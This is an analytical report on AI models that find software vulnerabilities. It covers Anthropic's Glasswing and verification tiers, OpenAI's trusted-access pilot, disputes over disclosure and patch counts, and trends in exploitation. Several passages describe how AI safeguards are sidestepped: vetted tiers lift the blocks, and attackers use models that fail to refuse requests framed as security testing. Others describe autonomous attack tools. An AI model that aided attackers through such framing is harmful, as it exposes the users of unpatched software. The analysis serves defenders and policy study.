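When funders publish grant amounts, readers can calculate the cost of each output, but they can't tell whether attackers found the funded software harder to break into. Adding up the funders' outputs can also count the same work twice. For example, Alpha-Omega's quarterly report lists a security training course at the Eclipse Foundation with 137 attendees among its grantees' achievements, then notes that the Sovereign Tech Agency paid for it.

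## What has early access to AI models for defenders achieved?

Anthropic has said little about who receives its grants, but it publishes running totals of the flaws its models find in open-source software. It cites much larger totals for the companies in its early-access program, while its critics cite much smaller ones. These figures differ mostly because they count different things. Even so, AI finds far more flaws than people fix.

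### Who gets access, and on what terms?

OpenAI began a pilot called Trusted Access for Cyber in February 2026, when GPT-5.3-Codex was its most capable model for security work. OpenAI trains the model to refuse clearly malicious requests, such as stealing passwords, and uses automated monitors to detect suspicious activity. These safeguards also hinder honest users, because a request to find vulnerabilities in "my code" may come from the code's owner or from someone planning an attack. The pilot therefore gives more freedom to users who establish their identity and trustworthiness. Researchers who need an even more permissive model can ask to join an invite-only group. Everyone must still follow rules against stealing data, making malware and testing systems without permission.

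Anthropic went further and kept its strongest model, Claude Mythos Preview, from the public. Project Glasswing started on April 7 with about 50 partners, who could use the model to scan their own code. They included Microsoft, Nvidia and Google, according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic expands Project Glasswing cybersecurity program to 150 more organizations* (2026). Anthropic later added 150 organizations from more than 15 countries, many of which work in power, water, healthcare or communications. Each had to meet Anthropic's security requirements first. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) estimates that a major attack on most of these partners could affect more than 100 million people.

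Choosing partners this way makes sense if the aim is to protect as many people as possible with each fix. It also gives two AI companies a say in which defenders get the best tools, as Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) points out. Anthropic expects hundreds of thousands of organizations, researchers and maintainers to need such tools, but about 200 organizations had access after the June expansion.

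In August, Anthropic started offering the model's results to customers who couldn't use the model directly. Its Claude Security product now scans a customer's code with Claude Mythos 5, the successor to Mythos Preview, and returns a list of flaws with suggested fixes. A person has to approve each patch. TNW's *Anthropic will give defenders what its strongest model finds, but not the* (2026) explains that this arrangement is appealing because the customer can't ask the model for an exploit.

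On October 6, Anthropic replaced these separate arrangements with a larger Cyber Verification Program. Anyone can use Anthropic's ordinary models, but their safeguards block most security work. Anthropic's *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (2026) describes three less restricted tiers, all of which include Mythos models. The company tested the safeguards on Claude Opus 5.5 with 50 tasks from the CyScenarioBench evaluation, and The Hacker News' *Anthropic Expands Claude Access for Vetted Cyber Teams as Glasswing Finds 129,000* (2026) gives the results.

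| Access | Permitted work | Tasks blocked, of 50 |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary user | Little security work | 50 |
| Defense Access | Responding to break-ins, analyzing malware, checking flaws | 46 |
| Red Team Access | The same, plus authorized test attacks | 0 |
| Specialized Access | Testing safety systems, for a few organizations | Not given |

With Red Team Access, the model completed 34 of the 50 tasks, the same number as with no safeguards. At that level of access, Anthropic relies on vetting customers properly, because the safeguards would not have stopped a customer who lied.

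Independent researchers, open-source maintainers and bug bounty hunters can apply only for Defense Access, according to Anthropic's support documentation. So an unpaid maintainer is limited to the tier that blocked 46 of the 50 tasks, while a company can apply for any tier. That may not matter much if maintainers rarely need to do the blocked tasks.

### From finding to fix

Under Glasswing, partners scan their own software and Anthropic scans open-source projects, of which it had covered more than 1,000 by May. Outsiders can measure only Anthropic's scanning. *Glasswing* (2026), from the German AI news site KIberblick, notes that if Microsoft or Cisco finds a flaw in its own product and quietly fixes it, the fix never appears in Anthropic's public records.

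For open-source software, Claude first identifies a possible vulnerability, which may be a crash or only a theory about what could go wrong. One of six outside security firms then tries to reproduce the problem, decides whether it is real, rates its severity and writes a report for the maintainer. Anthropic also sends maintainers some reports without this check, often because a maintainer has asked for everything.

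Anthropic's first results, published on May 22, focused on flaws of high or critical severity. Coopersmith (2026) copied that day's totals for all severities to a security mailing list in *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard*. The November figures come from the current version of the dashboard (Anthropic, 2026).

| Stage | May 22, high or critical | May 22, all | November 2, all |
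|---|---|---|---|
| Candidates | 6,202 | 23,019 | 37,966 |
| Checked by people | 1,752 | — | 6,376 |
| Confirmed as real | 1,587 | — | 6,009 |
| Reported to maintainers | 530 | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Of these, reported without a check | 175 | 1,129 | 3,225 |
| Known to have a patch | 75 | 97 | 629 |

By May, people had checked 28% (1,752) of the 6,202 findings that Claude rated high or critical. Dividing by all 23,019 candidates gives 8%, which is too low because the checked findings all came from the high or critical group.

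Between May and November, the share of reported findings with a known patch rose from 6% to 12%. Findings with a known patch still made up less than 2% of all candidates. As of early December, the announcements in Anthropic's *Security* section included no newer Glasswing results.

Some of the delay happens before maintainers are told about a flaw. The outside firms had confirmed 6,009 findings by November, but only 1,862 checked findings had reached maintainers. Some of the other 4,147 were duplicates or already known, but Anthropic acknowledges that many confirmed flaws are waiting because it and its partners lack the capacity to report them. Maintainers can't patch these flaws yet, and an attacker with a similar model might find them.

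### Why have maintainers fixed so few flaws?

In May, Anthropic gave several explanations for the low number of patches. Maintainers had 90 days to fix each flaw, and most of that time remained. Some had probably released fixes without announcing them, so Anthropic had to search for those patches itself. But it also called the low number a real problem, because its reports were adding to the work of already overloaded maintainers, some of whom had asked it to slow down.

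The 90-day period explains much less now. It had ended by August 20 for all 1,596 reports Anthropic had made by May 22. Even if all 629 patches in November's total were for those reports, they would cover only 39% of them. The share of real flaws fixed could be higher, since most of those reports had gone out unchecked and some were presumably wrong.

Anthropic also reported that serious flaws took an average of two weeks to patch. That average presumably covers only patched flaws, so a flaw that has waited four months for a fix doesn't raise it.

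Companies with paid staff can patch vulnerabilities much faster than volunteer maintainers. In the three weeks after Claude Security's launch, customers used Claude Opus 4.7 to patch over 2,100 vulnerabilities, more than 20 times as many as open-source maintainers had patched in response to Anthropic's reports. Anthropic attributes much of the difference to these customers fixing their own code, without having to persuade a volunteer. The comparison is rough, since Anthropic did not publish the severity of the flaws or say how many customers took part.

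The upstream patch gap that delays fixes for Android phones also delays open-source patches. Mythos Preview found a flaw in wolfSSL, a cryptography library that billions of devices use, and built an exploit that could forge the certificates that identify websites. A criminal could have used it to set up a fake bank site that looked legitimate. The project has patched the flaw, but each device's manufacturer has to include the new version in an update.

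Anthropic plans to shorten its disclosure deadlines. For flaws Anthropic reports from January 1, 2027, *Coordinated vulnerability disclosure for Claude-discovered vulnerabilities* sets a target of 30 days for critical and high severity flaws and 45 days for the rest. A maintainer who is making progress can get another 14 days. If a maintainer doesn't reply within 15 days, Anthropic will try an outside coordinator and then publish when the deadline expires.

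Maintainers had not replied to 1,452 (29%) of the reports Anthropic had sent by November 2. If that continues, the new policy could make many unpatched flaws public. Project Zero's deadlines put pressure on companies such as Microsoft, which can assign more engineers to a problem, but a volunteer with a full queue can't. But waiting gets riskier as more attackers obtain models that could find the same flaw. Anthropic promises to include draft patches where it can and to agree on a manageable pace before sending one project many reports. The harm from the shorter deadlines will depend largely on whether it keeps those promises.

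### Why do the published totals disagree?

The most critical account of Glasswing comes from Patrick Garrity, a researcher at the security company VulnCheck who has audited Anthropic's figures several times. In VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026), Garrity counts 217 fixed flaws out of 37,966 findings. Anthropic had announced 129,000 verified flaws a month earlier, and neither figure is made up.

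| Figure | What it counts | Period or date |
|---|---|---|
| 129,000 | Flaws that some partners said they had verified, mostly in their own software | April to July |
| 37,966 | Candidates from Anthropic's open-source scans, most of them unchecked | To November 2 |
| 629 | Reported open-source findings that Anthropic knows have a patch | To November 2 |
| 442 | CVEs that VulnCheck attributes to Anthropic | To November 9 |
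| 421 | The same measure as the 629 | Early September |
| 217 | Entries marked "fixed" in Anthropic's ledger | To November 2 |

The ledger is a public list of flaws that Anthropic has reported or plans to report. Until Anthropic reports a flaw to the maintainer, the entry shows only a date and a hash, a short code calculated from the flaw's details. After the report, the entry also shows the flaw's status, severity ratings and discovery date, but the details stay secret. Once Anthropic publishes the details, anyone can recalculate the hash to check that they haven't changed since the hash was posted.

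By November the ledger had 7,349 entries. Poireault (2026), in *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes*, gives Garrity's breakdown: 4,866 disclosed to maintainers, 217 fixed, 193 not yet reported, 1,654 duplicates and 419 withdrawn. The disclosed and fixed entries total 5,083, four fewer than the 5,087 reports on Anthropic's dashboard, so the two records seem to cover the same reports. If they do, about 400 reports that the dashboard lists as patched are still labeled "disclosed" in the ledger.

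Anthropic doesn't explain the mismatch. It may change the label only after a flaw's disclosure period ends, which would make the ledger lag behind. Garrity noticed a similar gap in September, when the dashboard listed 421 patches and the ledger listed 202, and suspected that nobody was checking the ledger carefully (Garrity (2026), in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*). Either way, the dashboard is the better guide to how many flaws have patches, although outsiders can't check each one.

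This changes one of VulnCheck's results. Garrity wrote that Anthropic had added nearly 12,000 findings in two months but only 15 fixes. On the dashboard, the number of patches rose by 208 over roughly the same period, about 14 times the increase Garrity reported. There were still 57 new candidates for every new patch.

Garrity's count of 442 CVEs comes from searching CVE records, security advisories, Linux code changes and the ledger for flaws that Anthropic found. The dashboard lists only 230 CVEs, all for findings in the ledger. CVEs also don't match findings one to one. Anthropic lists two CVE numbers for a single finding in the FreeBSD operating system, and two for another in FreeRDP, a remote-desktop program. Many fixed flaws have no CVE, since maintainers decide whether to publish an advisory.

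Garrity calculates that the 442 CVEs make up about 0.5% of all CVEs published in 2026. This is a fair measure of how much Anthropic has added to the public catalog under its own name. But it underestimates what the models have found, because a partner that fixes a flaw in an internal system has no reason to request a CVE.

The count of 129,000 flaws comes from a survey that only some partners answered, and the partners verified the flaws themselves. Anthropic says it verified another 5,500 in open-source software between April and October, and reports that more than 33,000 of the combined total, about a quarter, were of high or critical severity. It did not announce how many of the 129,000 the partners had fixed.

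Anthropic expects the true impact to be at least five times higher, because so many partners are missing from the survey. That would mean over 600,000 flaws. But the partners that answered may be the ones that used the model most, in which case multiplying their results would exaggerate the total. Readers can't check this because Anthropic has not published the number of respondents or each one's results.

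Anthropic also says it fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its own internal systems. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says It Fixed More Than 18,000 Internal Security Issues* (2026) reports this figure separately from the 629 open-source patches. Adding the two numbers would be misleading, because an "issue" may be something much less serious than a vulnerability, such as a badly chosen setting.

### How good are the findings?

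The outside firms confirmed 94.2% of the 6,376 findings they checked. That rate is impressive, but according to Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026), the true positives include duplicates and flaws that the maintainer won't fix, for instance because an attacker could rarely reach the code. The firms also checked the more serious findings first, so the rate may be lower among the other 31,590 candidates.

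VulnCheck asked how the true positive rate could rise while duplicates piled up. The definition answers that, but VulnCheck also misread the duplicates as a sign that other people were finding and fixing the flaws while Anthropic delayed. In the ledger, "duplicate" means Claude found the same bug more than once and another entry covers it. Anthropic marks findings that repeat an already known issue as withdrawn instead. KIberblick also concluded that part of VulnCheck's criticism holds up and part depends on a reading that the figures don't support.

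The headline total is still probably too high because it includes duplicates. They make up 23% of the ledger, and if they are as common among all 37,966 candidates, about 8,500 of those are repeats.

Unchecked reports may also have wasted maintainers' time. According to Poireault, Anthropic had sent nearly 5,000 of them by October to maintainers who wanted everything. By November 2 the dashboard total had fallen to 3,225 because Anthropic had stopped counting duplicates and some withdrawn findings, which suggests that around a third of the reports were duplicates or mistakes.

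VulnCheck's worry about delay is reasonable, even though the duplicates don't support it. By September, Garrity had found 18 flaws in the ledger that maintainers had patched before Anthropic reported them. An earlier VulnCheck audit describes an OpenSSL flaw that the security company AISLE had found and supplied a fix for well before Anthropic's report. In these cases, Anthropic's reports added nothing because other defenders had already found the flaws, but the rediscoveries also show that others, possibly including attackers, could find them.

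Claude also overrates how serious its findings are. Among ledger entries that both Claude and maintainers had rated as of September, Claude rated 91.5% high or critical, while maintainers rated only 51.3% that way. Maintainers must therefore have given lower ratings to at least 44% of the entries Claude rated high or critical. Of the 1,752 serious findings the outside firms had checked by May, they rejected 165 as false and downgraded another 493.

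Anthropic reports the most serious findings first, so the 91.5% is not typical of Claude's ratings. In May, Claude rated only 27% of all candidates high or critical. Maintainers may also underrate flaws in their own code, though they usually know better than an outsider which parts an attacker can reach. Garrity thinks a prompt written by an expert in rating severity could make Claude's ratings more accurate. For now, a maintainer who relies on those ratings to decide what to fix first will often start with the wrong flaw.

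curl, whose founder had already closed its bounty because of AI slop, shows what this is like for one project. Mythos first reported five findings there. Daniel Stenberg's team judged three to be false and one to be an ordinary bug, which left one real vulnerability.

curl later received 45 reports from Anthropic, many more than the first time. On November 6, Stenberg published the status of 34 of them. The team had rejected 19 as vulnerabilities, confirmed six as low severity and not yet decided on nine. That is a confirmation rate of 24% among the 25 decided reports, far below the outside firms' 94.2%.

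The curl figure isn't comparable to Anthropic's true positive rate, though VulnCheck treats it as evidence against that rate. curl's reports came through OSS Scanner, where no person checks them first. Some of the 19 may be real bugs that don't threaten security. curl's code is also unusually well tested, so few serious flaws may be left to find.

The bug reports that curl used to pay for are a fairer comparison. Curl's team confirmed about 15% of them up to October 2024 and less than 5% in 2025. Claude's unchecked reports had a higher confirmation rate, although 25 reports is a small sample.

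Maintainers have to sign up for OSS Scanner, and Anthropic selects projects by criteria similar to those of Google's OSS-Fuzz, such as how many other projects depend on the code and whether it handles data from untrusted sources. Brand-new projects don't usually qualify. The scanner may suit a well-staffed project, but maintainers have to do the checking themselves, without pay from Anthropic, which otherwise pays firms to do it.

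### What have the partners done with access?

The best public example is Mozilla's Firefox browser. While testing Mythos Preview, Mozilla found and fixed 271 vulnerabilities in Firefox 150. Firefox received 6,066 valid reports between 2012 and 2022, or roughly 50 a month, so one round of testing produced more than five months' worth.

In an earlier project, Anthropic used Claude to scan nearly 6,000 files of Firefox code and sent Mozilla 112 reports. Mozilla had encouraged Anthropic to send all its findings in bulk without checking each one, and fixed most of the problems in Firefox 148. Many of the problems were apparently ordinary bugs. Anthropic describes the 271 vulnerabilities in Firefox 150 as more than ten times the number Mozilla found in Firefox 148 with Claude Opus 4.6, so that number was at most 27.

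Unlike most of the open-source projects Anthropic scans, Mozilla has paid engineers who can check and fix hundreds of flaws. It also controls Firefox's releases, and the browser can update itself on most people's computers. These conditions probably matter as much as the model.

Cloudflare, which runs part of the internet's infrastructure, found 2,000 bugs in its most important systems and rated 400 of them high or critical. Its team considered the false positive rate better than that of human testers. Cloudflare runs these systems itself, so a fix can protect its customers without them having to install anything. Anthropic's May update doesn't report how many of the bugs Cloudflare had fixed.

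Several other partners reported finding flaws more than ten times as fast as before. This has led to more patches. One release from the security company Palo Alto Networks contained over five times as many as usual, and Microsoft expects its own totals to keep growing for some time. Customers who install these updates promptly are safer, but those who delay could end up worse off, because attackers can study the additional patches to find flaws that these customers haven't yet fixed.

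Nearly all of these results are outputs, but Anthropic describes one prevented loss, at a partner bank it doesn't name. A criminal had broken into a customer's email account and made fake phone calls to arrange a $1.5 million transfer, and Mythos Preview helped the bank detect and stop it. This is a more direct benefit than any count of flaws, but it didn't involve finding vulnerabilities, and outsiders can't tell whether the bank's existing checks would have caught the fraud anyway.

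### What do two exploited flaws out of 442 mean?

VulnCheck found that attackers had exploited two of the 442 CVEs, or 0.45%. One lets a stranger read the database of a website that runs on Ghost, a publishing program. The other lets an attacker forge a login session in Rejetto HTTP File Server, a file-sharing program. Garrity, who has suspected that Glasswing was mainly marketing, takes the low number as evidence that the flaws are not very useful to attackers.

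VulnCheck and Anthropic both have a commercial interest in this question. VulnCheck sells data on which vulnerabilities attackers use, and customers have more reason to buy that data if they believe most new flaws can safely wait. Anthropic sells the models that find the flaws. But Garrity publishes the list of CVEs, so anyone can check the count.

The same result could also mean that the program is working. If attackers would otherwise have found and used 5% of the 442 flaws, or about 22, then patches stopped them in 20 cases. But the patches made no difference if attackers would only ever have used two.

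| | Patches stop most attacks | Patches make no difference |
|---|---|---|
| Flaws attackers would have used without the program | 22 | 2 |
| Flaws the program kept from them | 20 | 0 |
| Flaws they used anyway | 2 | 2 |

VulnCheck can observe only the last row, which is the same in both cases.

Comparing the rate with those for other flaws doesn't settle the question either. Attackers are known to have exploited about 0.2% of the flaws in the Chromium data and 0.4% of those in Firefox, so the 0.45% for Anthropic's flaws is quite ordinary. It is below the 1% that Mosk found for disclosed vulnerabilities in general, but the sample is too small for the difference to mean much. If the true rate for Anthropic's flaws were 1%, there would be almost a one-in-five chance of seeing two or fewer exploited.

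The count was also taken early. Garrity's list had about 300 CVEs in late September, so roughly a third of the 442 had been added in the six weeks or so before the count. Attackers may not have had time to exploit those, and some attacks may have gone unnoticed.

For the two exploited flaws, the timing of the attacks matters. If attackers used a flaw before its patch was available, Anthropic had found a dangerous flaw but the fix came too late. If they started afterward, they may have learned about the flaw from the patch or the advisory, and the program may have caused the attacks.

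The 442 published flaws are also the wrong sample for judging how dangerous the models are, because most came with a patch and defenders have had a chance to act on them. Anthropic's warning was about what attackers could do with a similar model against software that nobody has fixed. On November 2, most of the 5,087 reported findings remained unfixed, though an unknown share of them are false, and maintainers had not yet heard about thousands of confirmed flaws.

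## Are attackers finding it harder?

If defensive programs were shifting the balance toward defenders, attackers would have to spend more on each break-in. Nobody publishes what attackers spend, so researchers track measures that should change with it, such as how many flaws attackers exploit, how soon they exploit them, and how many breaches begin that way. Most of these measures moved in attackers' favor in 2025 and 2026, but they also change when investigators get better at noticing attacks.

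### How many flaws do attackers exploit?

*Look What You Made Us Patch* (Charrier, Sadowski and colleagues, 2026) reports that Google's threat intelligence group found 90 zero-days in 2025, compared with 78 in 2024 and a record 100 in 2023. The count goes up when detection improves and down when attackers hide better.

The group's later analysis, *Vulnerability Discovery and Exploitation Trends in the AI Era* (Google Threat Intelligence Group, 2026), covers the period to August 2026. Attackers used an average of 11 zero-days a month in 2026, up from 8 in 2025 (Markovic, 2026, *The vulnerabilities AI finds are the ones attackers want*). At that pace the year would end with about 132, well above the record. However, 22 of the year's zero-days came in August (Markovic, 2026, *Google finds AI agent writing and launching exploits*), and without that month the average would be 9 or 10.

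More zero-days can also mean that attacks have become harder. Phone makers have added so many barriers that some attackers now need three or more flaws for a single attack, and each flaw is counted separately. This is one reason mobile zero-days rose from 9 in 2024 to 15 in 2025. Another is that researchers recovered more complete sets of flaws, whereas before they sometimes found only one of the several used in an attack.

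Browsers provide the best evidence that defense can work. They accounted for less than 10% of zero-days in 2025, far below their share in 2021 and 2022. Charrier and colleagues think the share fell partly because browsers are better protected and partly because attackers have become harder to observe. In 2025, attackers had to use flaws in the operating system or hardware to break out of the browser's sandbox, the walled-off area where it runs web pages.

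Meanwhile, attackers went after business software and equipment, which had 43 zero-days in 2025, a record 48% of the total. About half were in security and networking products, where basic mistakes such as failing to check input were common. The true number is probably higher, because most routers and similar devices can't run the software that detects intrusions. Criminals seeking money used nine zero-days, up from five in 2024 and close to the ten in 2023, so rising costs do not seem to have driven them out.

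Counts of all exploited flaws, including n-days, vary widely. *State of Exploitation 1H-2026* (Garrity, 2026) gives VulnCheck's total for the first half of 2026, and the *Global Threat Intelligence Report* gives totals from Flashpoint, its publisher, and CISA.

| Who counted | Period in 2026 | Exploited flaws |
|---|---|---|
| VulnCheck | January to June | 495 |
| Flashpoint | January to June | 239 |
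| CISA | January to June | 82 |
| Google | January to August | 141 |

VulnCheck counts old flaws if the first evidence of exploitation is new, while Google's total covers flaws that were both disclosed and exploited during the period. CISA's catalog misses many exploited flaws. VulnCheck runs real, vulnerable computers to attract attackers, and of the 61 newly exploited flaws it saw attackers use on them, only 12 were in CISA's catalog. But VulnCheck's count also depends on record-keeping. It rose sharply for flaws published from 2024 onward, apparently because WordPress security companies began assigning many more CVEs to flaws in website plugins.

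VulnCheck counted 495 known exploited flaws, 10% more than in the previous six months. The number of published CVEs grew by 45%, so the share of new CVEs known to be exploited fell to 1.4%, from a peak of 2.7% in late 2023. Finding thousands of flaws that no attacker wants would also lower that share, without making anyone safer.

VulnCheck's data show no increase in the number of flaws exploited by the day their CVE is published. In the first half of 2026, attackers exploited 116 of the 495 flaws (23.4%) that early. *State of Exploitation 2026* (VulnCheck, 2026) implies about 128 per half-year in 2025. This doesn't fit well with the rise in Google's zero-day count, although VulnCheck's data end before the August jump.

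### How quickly do they exploit them?

Mandiant, Google's incident-response business, measures time-to-exploit, which *The find-fix asymmetry* (2026) describes as the gap between a patch's release and the first known attack. The average fell from 63 days in 2018 to −1 in 2024 and an estimated −7 in 2025, according to Help Net Security's *Attackers are handing off access in 22 seconds, Mandiant finds*. A negative number means the attack came before the patch. Breaker Rolfe (2024) reported in *Google Mandiant* that the average was already down to five days in 2023, so most of the drop happened before today's AI models.

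Patching can still prevent attacks when the average is −7 days. Suppose attackers first exploit seven flaws 20 days before the patch and three flaws 23 days after it. The average is about −7, but a company that installs patches within two weeks avoids attacks through the last three. The average for a recent year may also be too low, because investigators have had less time to see exploitation that starts long after a patch.

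VulnCheck instead reports a median, counted from the CVE's publication. It fell from 120 days in 2025 to 80 days in the first half of 2026. Better monitoring could explain part of the drop, since investigators would notice the same attacks sooner. Attackers exploited about 200 flaws within 31 days of publication in the first half of 2026, close to the 196 and 194 that Garrity gives for 2024 and 2025.

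### Are organizations patching in time?

Verizon, the US telecom company, collects breach data from police, incident-response firms and other organizations. Its 2026 report covers more than 22,000 breaches from the year ending in October 2025. In 31% of the breaches with a known entry point, attackers got in by exploiting a vulnerability, up from 20% a year earlier, according to CyberScoop's *Attackers hit vulnerabilities hard last year, making exploits the top entry point*. Exploiting vulnerabilities was more common than using stolen passwords for the first time in the report's 19-year history.

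This is a share of breaches, so it would also rise if attackers used stolen passwords less. It could also change if different organizations contributed data. Still, *M-Trends 2026* (Kutscher, 2026) reports almost the same share, 32%, in Mandiant's investigations, where exploits have been the most common way in for six years.

Patching got worse over the same period. Organizations fully fixed only 26% of the flaws in CISA's catalog, down from 38%, and the median time to fix one rose from 32 to 43 days. Verizon blames the growing number of flaws. The median organization had 16 catalog flaws to patch in 2025, up from 11 in 2024. At the average rates, it would have fixed about four each year (38% of 11 and 26% of 16). This estimate is rough because it applies an overall percentage to a median, but it suggests that organizations fixed about as many flaws as before and had more to fix.

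AI probably had little to do with this. Verizon (2026) notes that its data predate the latest models. The data therefore describe the defenses organizations had just before AI started producing flaws in bulk.

### What do exploits cost?

Exploit prices measure attackers' costs more directly. Brokers buy working exploits from researchers and resell them, mostly to governments. In 2019 one broker, Crowdfense, advertised up to $3 million for an exploit that takes over an iPhone or Android phone. By 2024 it was offering $5 million to $7 million for iPhone exploits. This increase fits Google's account of phones becoming harder to attack.

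But these are advertised prices, and a broker may set them high to attract sellers. They also rise when more governments want to buy, even if exploits are no harder to make. A buyer can also reuse an exploit, so one that costs $7 million and is used against 1,000 people costs $7,000 per victim. Commercial surveillance companies spread the cost further by serving many customers. In 2025, Google for the first time attributed more zero-days to these companies than to traditional state spy groups.

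Phone exploits are also among the most expensive, so their prices aren't a good guide to the cost of breaking into a hospital's VPN. And the 2024 prices predate the current AI models, so they can't show whether AI has made exploits cheaper.

### What have attackers done with AI?

Mandiant did not consider 2025 a year in which breaches resulted directly from AI. The evidence of AI's role in attacks is stronger for 2026. Google's *Read our new report on AI-powered threats and our latest defenses* describes the first zero-day exploit that the company believes an attacker developed with AI. The attacker planned to use it widely, but Google says its discovery of the exploit may have prevented that.

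In November, Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) reported that the group had found an exposed server running a system called exploit_agent, which was connected to several AI models. The system compares the code of popular web applications before and after a patch, looks for the flaw, writes an exploit and runs it without a human. The server also held data stolen from victims. Otto (2026), in *Google says Russian-speaking hackers ran the first fully automated AI cyberattack*, attributes the operation to Russian speakers, and Markovic reports that the operator seemed interested in French media, entertainment and education websites.

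Attackers can use ARTEX instead of building such a system themselves. It is a free tool, released in July 2026 for authorized security testing, that lets any large language model carry out most stages of an attack. The FBI's *Threat Overview of ARTEX Autonomous Penetration Testing Framework* (2026) reports that attackers were using it by August. In some intrusions, they gained privileged access less than three hours after first targeting the victim. They stole the personal information of about 67,000 people from South Korean financial institutions, and got access to more than 2,250 customers' systems through a cloud backup service. The FBI says the tool lets people with little technical skill attack several targets at once.

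That reduces the labor an attack takes, but it is unclear by how much, because the FBI has published no count of incidents. In a second notice on December 5, the agency said people still choose the targets and supervise the attacks, according to ThreatRoundup's *FBI* (2026).

The public record probably overrepresents clumsy attackers. Google says these tools "trade stealth for velocity" and leave traces that make them easier to catch. It found exploit_agent only because somebody had left the server exposed. A careful attacker who uses AI to find a zero-day and exploits it by hand may look no different from one who doesn't use AI.

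### How long was the head start?

Anthropic's partners had a head start of four to seven months at most before attackers could automate attacks on known or simple flaws, but their head start in finding difficult zero-days may not have ended. Anthropic gave the first partners Mythos Preview on April 7, 2026. Attackers were using ARTEX by August, about four months later, and Google's report on exploit_agent came out seven months after Glasswing began. Google says the tools attackers are running, including ARTEX, can find and exploit simple vulnerabilities, and exploit_agent starts from a patch instead of searching from scratch. Neither case shows that attackers have a model as good as Mythos Preview at finding new flaws.

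Attackers may not need the best model. ARTEX works with Claude and GPT, but the FBI found that the Chinese company DeepSeek's Flash models were the most popular among attackers. These models are cheap and capable enough, and they didn't visibly refuse requests that attackers presented as security testing. Anthropic's safeguards don't help against someone using a different company's model.

Withdrawing a tool after its release doesn't help much either. ARTEX's developer took it off GitHub on October 8, but copies and a paid version remained available (Greig 2026, *FBI flash alert says Artex tool automating cyberattacks at ‘machine speed’*). A scan of the web from June 1 to November 24 found 8,427 ARTEX control panels, 7,596 of which first appeared after the removal. Some of the panels belong to researchers and legitimate testers.

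Four months is also short compared with the time it takes to fix a flaw. If a software maker uses the full 90 days to release a patch and a customer takes Verizon's median of 43 days to install it, the fix takes 133 days. A flaw reported on April 7 would then be fixed on August 18, when attackers were already using ARTEX. To benefit from the head start, a defender had to move faster than that or control both the software and its updates, as Mozilla and Cloudflare do.

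### Did larger patch releases bring more attacks?

The number of CVEs published each month more than doubled, from 5,045 in January 2026 to 10,740 in August. Microsoft fixed a record 1,407 flaws in its October release, according to Help Net Security's *November 2026 Patch Tuesday forecast* (2026). Since patches help attackers find flaws, more patches should lead to more n-day attacks.

Google's figures show an increase in exploited flaws. It counted 127 in 2025, of which 90 were zero-days, leaving 37 n-days. From January to August 2026 it counted 141, of which about 88 were zero-days, leaving about 53 n-days. N-days rose from about three a month to almost seven, and zero-days from 7.5 a month to about 11, so each accounts for about half of the growth. Google, however, thinks n-days account for most of it, and that attackers may be using AI to study patches.

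Google's count of exploited flaws that it rates high risk grew even faster, from 28 in all of 2025 to 75 in eight months, a fourfold increase in the monthly rate.

Attackers can quickly exploit flaws that AI helps find. An AI research agent called Hacktron discovered a flaw in BeyondTrust's remote-access software. Within four days of its disclosure, one group of attackers was exploiting it, and five more groups had joined in by the end of the week. Someone else might have found the flaw later if Hacktron had not.

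But attackers still use almost none of the flaws that get patched. When the October release came out, Microsoft had confirmed attacks using only one of its 1,407 flaws. Attackers don't seem to use AI-found flaws more often than others, although Google says half of AI-found flaws let an attacker run code remotely, compared with 26% of other flaws. VulnCheck knew of attacks using 14 of 1,061 AI-found flaws, or 1.3%, about the same rate as for flaws in general.

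These data give a rough value for the share of revealed flaws that attackers exploit (*w* in the earlier worked example). VulnCheck's 200 early-exploited flaws are about 0.6% of the roughly 35,000 CVEs published in the first half of 2026. Leaving out the 116 that attackers were using by publication day lowers the share to about 0.2%. Both shares are far below the 12% at which patches did net harm in that example.

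However, the example assumed that attackers would have found 5% of the flaws anyway, which may be much too high. At 0.5%, the break-even point is 1.2% when 70% of users update in time, and 0.2% when 32% do. Publishing more patches would still benefit users who update quickly, but could have no net benefit, or even do harm, where most are slow. The net effect remains uncertain because undetected attacks would raise both the exploited share and the break-even point.

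### Who gains from AI in the long run?

Garrity argues that giving defenders better models is more likely to help them strengthen software than to help attackers find flaws first. A software maker can scan its code before release, and one fix protects every later user. Enough searching for flaws could also bring software to the part of Garfinkel and Dafoe's curve that favors defenders. Charrier and colleagues expect AI agents to help software makers fix flaws before anyone exploits them, but they expect attackers to speed up too.

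Garrity reports that early exploitation stayed flat while disclosures surged. This evidence covers only the first half of 2026, before ARTEX and the August jump in zero-days, and Garrity acknowledges that exploitation often becomes visible months or years after disclosure.

The argument that attackers have the advantage rests on slow patching. Verizon's researchers think organizations have "too many vulnerabilities and not enough time for patching all of them". New AI models will probably make this worse, according to CPO Magazine's *Verizon 2026 DBIR* (2026). Kelli Vanderlee, who co-wrote Google's analysis, told The Record that Google expects AI-assisted discovery and exploitation to keep growing in the short to medium term.

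Suppose a company takes 43 days to install a patch and attackers take 30 days to turn that patch into an exploit. The company is exposed for 13 days. If AI cuts the attackers' work to one day, the exposure rises to 42 days, even though the company patches as fast as before. To get back to 13 days, it would have to install patches within 14 days.

Both sides could be right about different periods. Makers may eventually fix most of the flaws that AI can find, but attackers have the advantage while customers are still installing the fixes. The 2026 data fit this fairly well, since Google counted more n-day attacks and well-protected browsers held up. How long this transition lasts depends mainly on organizations that patch slowly, which most of these programs don't fund. Tenable's *Key findings from the Verizon DBIR 2026* describes security teams as falling further behind. Devices that never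 get updates will stay vulnerable until someone replaces them.

### Why no program can claim credit or take the blame

Several defensive programs cover the same products. Browsers improved while Google and Mozilla were paying bounties, Project Zero was enforcing its deadlines, and developers were adding sandboxes and automatic updates. Attackers also became harder to observe, and the total doesn't show how much each of these factors contributed.

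The bad trends are equally hard to attribute to a program. Exploitation rose after Glasswing began, but it was already rising before then. Rapid7 (2026) counted 146 newly disclosed serious flaws that attackers exploited in 2025, up from 71 the year before. Exploitation might have been worse without Glasswing, but estimating how much worse would require a comparison group.

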